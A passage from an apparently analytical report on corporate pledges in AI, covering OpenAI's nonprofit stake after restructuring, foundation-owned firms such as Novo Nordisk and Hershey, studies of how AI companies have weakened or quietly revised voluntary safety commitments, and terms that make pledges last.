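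The nonprofit's final share of 26 percent was well above the 9 to 19 percent reported in January 2025, but only slightly above the 24 percent implied by the reports Transformer relayed in late 2024. Its dollar value also rose with OpenAI's valuation, which had reached $500 billion by the closing. For each early report, the table separates the effect of the change in share from the effect of the change in valuation.

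| Early report | Stake at the time | Same percentage of $500 billion | Gain from the higher valuation | Gain from the higher percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024: 24 percent | $37.5 billion | $119 billion | $82 billion | $11 billion |
| January 2025: 19 percent | $30 billion | $95 billion | $65 billion | $35 billion |
| January 2025: 9 percent | $30 billion | $45 billion | $15 billion | $85 billion |

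Bargaining may therefore have gained the nonprofit anywhere from $11 billion to $85 billion. Even that range is uncertain, because the early figures came from press reports rather than formal offers. The attorneys general may not have been responsible for all of the gain. Zingales thought Musk's bid had set a minimum price, although OpenAI called the bid a sham.

Officials are also open to pressure. OpenAI executives had privately discussed leaving California if the state blocked the restructuring, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Obsolete cites. Altman later said he had assured Attorney General Rob Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if California sued. Bonta answers to the voters of a state with about 0.5 percent of the world's population. In its letter to him, OpenAI discussed its work with Californian charities at length. That could help explain why the final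 agreement protects nonprofit control and a California headquarters but sets no minimum for what people elsewhere should receive.

According to Chan Loui, if attorneys general lack the resources or political will to act, a court can in rare cases let another party with a special interest in a charity's purpose sue on the public's behalf. That party might be a group of employees or a foundation concerned with AI safety.

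### Companies that foundations have owned for decades

Some pledges have lasted much longer than OpenAI's caps. Foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and other European companies. Typically, a founder gives the shares to a foundation irrevocably, and the foundation's charter makes preserving the company its main goal. The founder's heirs can't sell the shares, and the foundation has no owners to demand dividends.

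Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish foundations were more stable owners than other controlling shareholders, and that the companies they owned changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than others. Foundation ownership doesn't necessarily cause all of these differences, because founders may choose it for companies that are already stable. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research.

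A foundation could control a company for a century and still give away very little. Lüders and Thomsen (2024) write that "sizable dividends" pay for the foundations' philanthropy. Lüders is an executive at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, so he is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is straightforward. The company earns a steady profit and pays part of it to the foundation, which gives the money away without selling its shares. The OpenAI Foundation can't yet rely on such dividends.

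Eldar and Ørberg's *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* distinguishes two reasons for a nonprofit to control a company. Novo Nordisk's foundation controls the company for income, and the company tries to make money much as its competitors do. The main danger in this case is that the profits never reach the people the foundation should help. OpenAI's nonprofit originally controlled its company to make it serve a social purpose. In that case, the main danger comes from outside investors who want the company to put profit first.

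Eldar and Ørberg think the 2025 restructuring moved OpenAI toward the income model. If so, Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg are better precedents for OpenAI now than they were in 2019, and the Foundation's grants matter more than they used to. OpenAI's letter instead compared the company to the browser maker Mozilla, which a nonprofit also controls. But Mozilla has no outside shareholders pressing for profits.

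Research reviewed in the Harvard chapter suggests that these arrangements work better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. This could be a problem for OpenAI, because its two boards largely overlap.

In the United States, a charitable trust with assets of about $23 billion has controlled the Hershey chocolate company for more than a century. An anthropologist who grew up in the company's hometown and later studied the trust writes in HistPhil (2025) that philanthropy can turn corporate power to the public good, but "only under relentless external scrutiny", which would mean that even a long-lasting ownership structure needs continued outside oversight.

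### How AI companies have kept their safety promises

Almost none of the promises to share AGI's gains have come due, so researchers have mostly studied promises about safety. Companies made both kinds voluntarily, and often before they expected to bear the full cost.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Two people scored each answer separately, agreeing about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest at 13 percent.

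Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to sell them, but 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. A zero may mean only that a company published no evidence, and some secrecy about security is sensible. Still, the pattern fits the idea that companies keep promises most reliably when doing so is good for business.

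At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight had still not done so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and found the wording so vague that it was often hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. A company that adopted the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

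*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) comes closest to testing the skeptic's final step because it follows promises over time. Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive safety frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version of its framework made outside evaluation discretionary and did not mention this in its list of changes.

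The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all the changes were weakenings. Zhu also relied heavily on language models to classify the changes, and no second person checked the results independently. But three sets of model classifications agreed closely on which changes mattered and on their direction, so the overall tendency is probably real.

Promises to pause are the closest parallel to a profit pledge, because a company gives up nothing until it approaches the danger the promise describes. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they neared certain red lines. The institute campaigns for stricter AI safety, but it had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest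 overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C.

A company may have good reasons for such a change. If its rivals won't stop, it could lose its lead by pausing alone, without making anyone safer. But the company itself usually decides whether those reasons are good enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes AI laboratories in general for defining safety, judging their own performance and revising their commitments unilaterally.

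### Terms that help a pledge last

These cases suggest several ways to make a pledge harder to abandon, the most important being to require consent from someone who would lose if the company weakened it. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to remove the caps, but Microsoft gained uncapped shares from the change, so its veto did not protect the public. The nonprofit's directors represented the side that stood to lose, but they also oversaw a company that badly wanted the deal. An independent charity with its own lawyers would have been a tougher negotiator. A pledge also needs a named enforcer with a clear right to sue. The attorneys general filled that role for OpenAI's nonprofit.

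Early payment helps because a company can't easily take back what it has already given. Suppose Northfold, the hypothetical developer, promises a charity 5 percent of its shares when AGI arrives. If it breaks the promise the day before, the charity gets nothing. If it instead promises half a percent every January for ten years and stops after the seventh payment, the charity keeps 3.5 percent. The first missed payment would also be obvious, even if people disagreed about whether AGI had arrived.

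When a pledge's terms are public, people can notice quieter changes to them. OpenAI never announced the yearly increases in its profit caps, so the public learned about them from journalists and later from a trial. Zhu found that companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 64 percent of significant changes to their safety frameworks, and that companies hid weakenings more often than improvements. Even when vague mentions counted, 30 percent of the changes were missing. Anthropic's marked-up copy of one revision showed all five significant changes, but the company's written summaries left two unclear. California and the European Union require companies to explain revisions to these frameworks, but Zhu recommends that companies list every significant change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Developers could do the same for profit pledges at almost no cost.

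The other terms are more expensive because they deter investors. The Harvard chapter suggests reducing this problem with a low-interest loan that converts into shares if the company abandons its mission. A charity might lend Northfold $10 billion at 1 percent interest when a bank would charge 6 percent, saving it $500 million a year. If Northfold dropped its pledge, the loan would convert into new shares for the charity, diluting everyone else's. Shareholders would then have a financial reason to keep the pledge, at least while the penalty exceeded what they could gain by breaking it. It would be hard to find enough lenders willing to accept such a low return, since charities could match only a small part of what investors have put into OpenAI.
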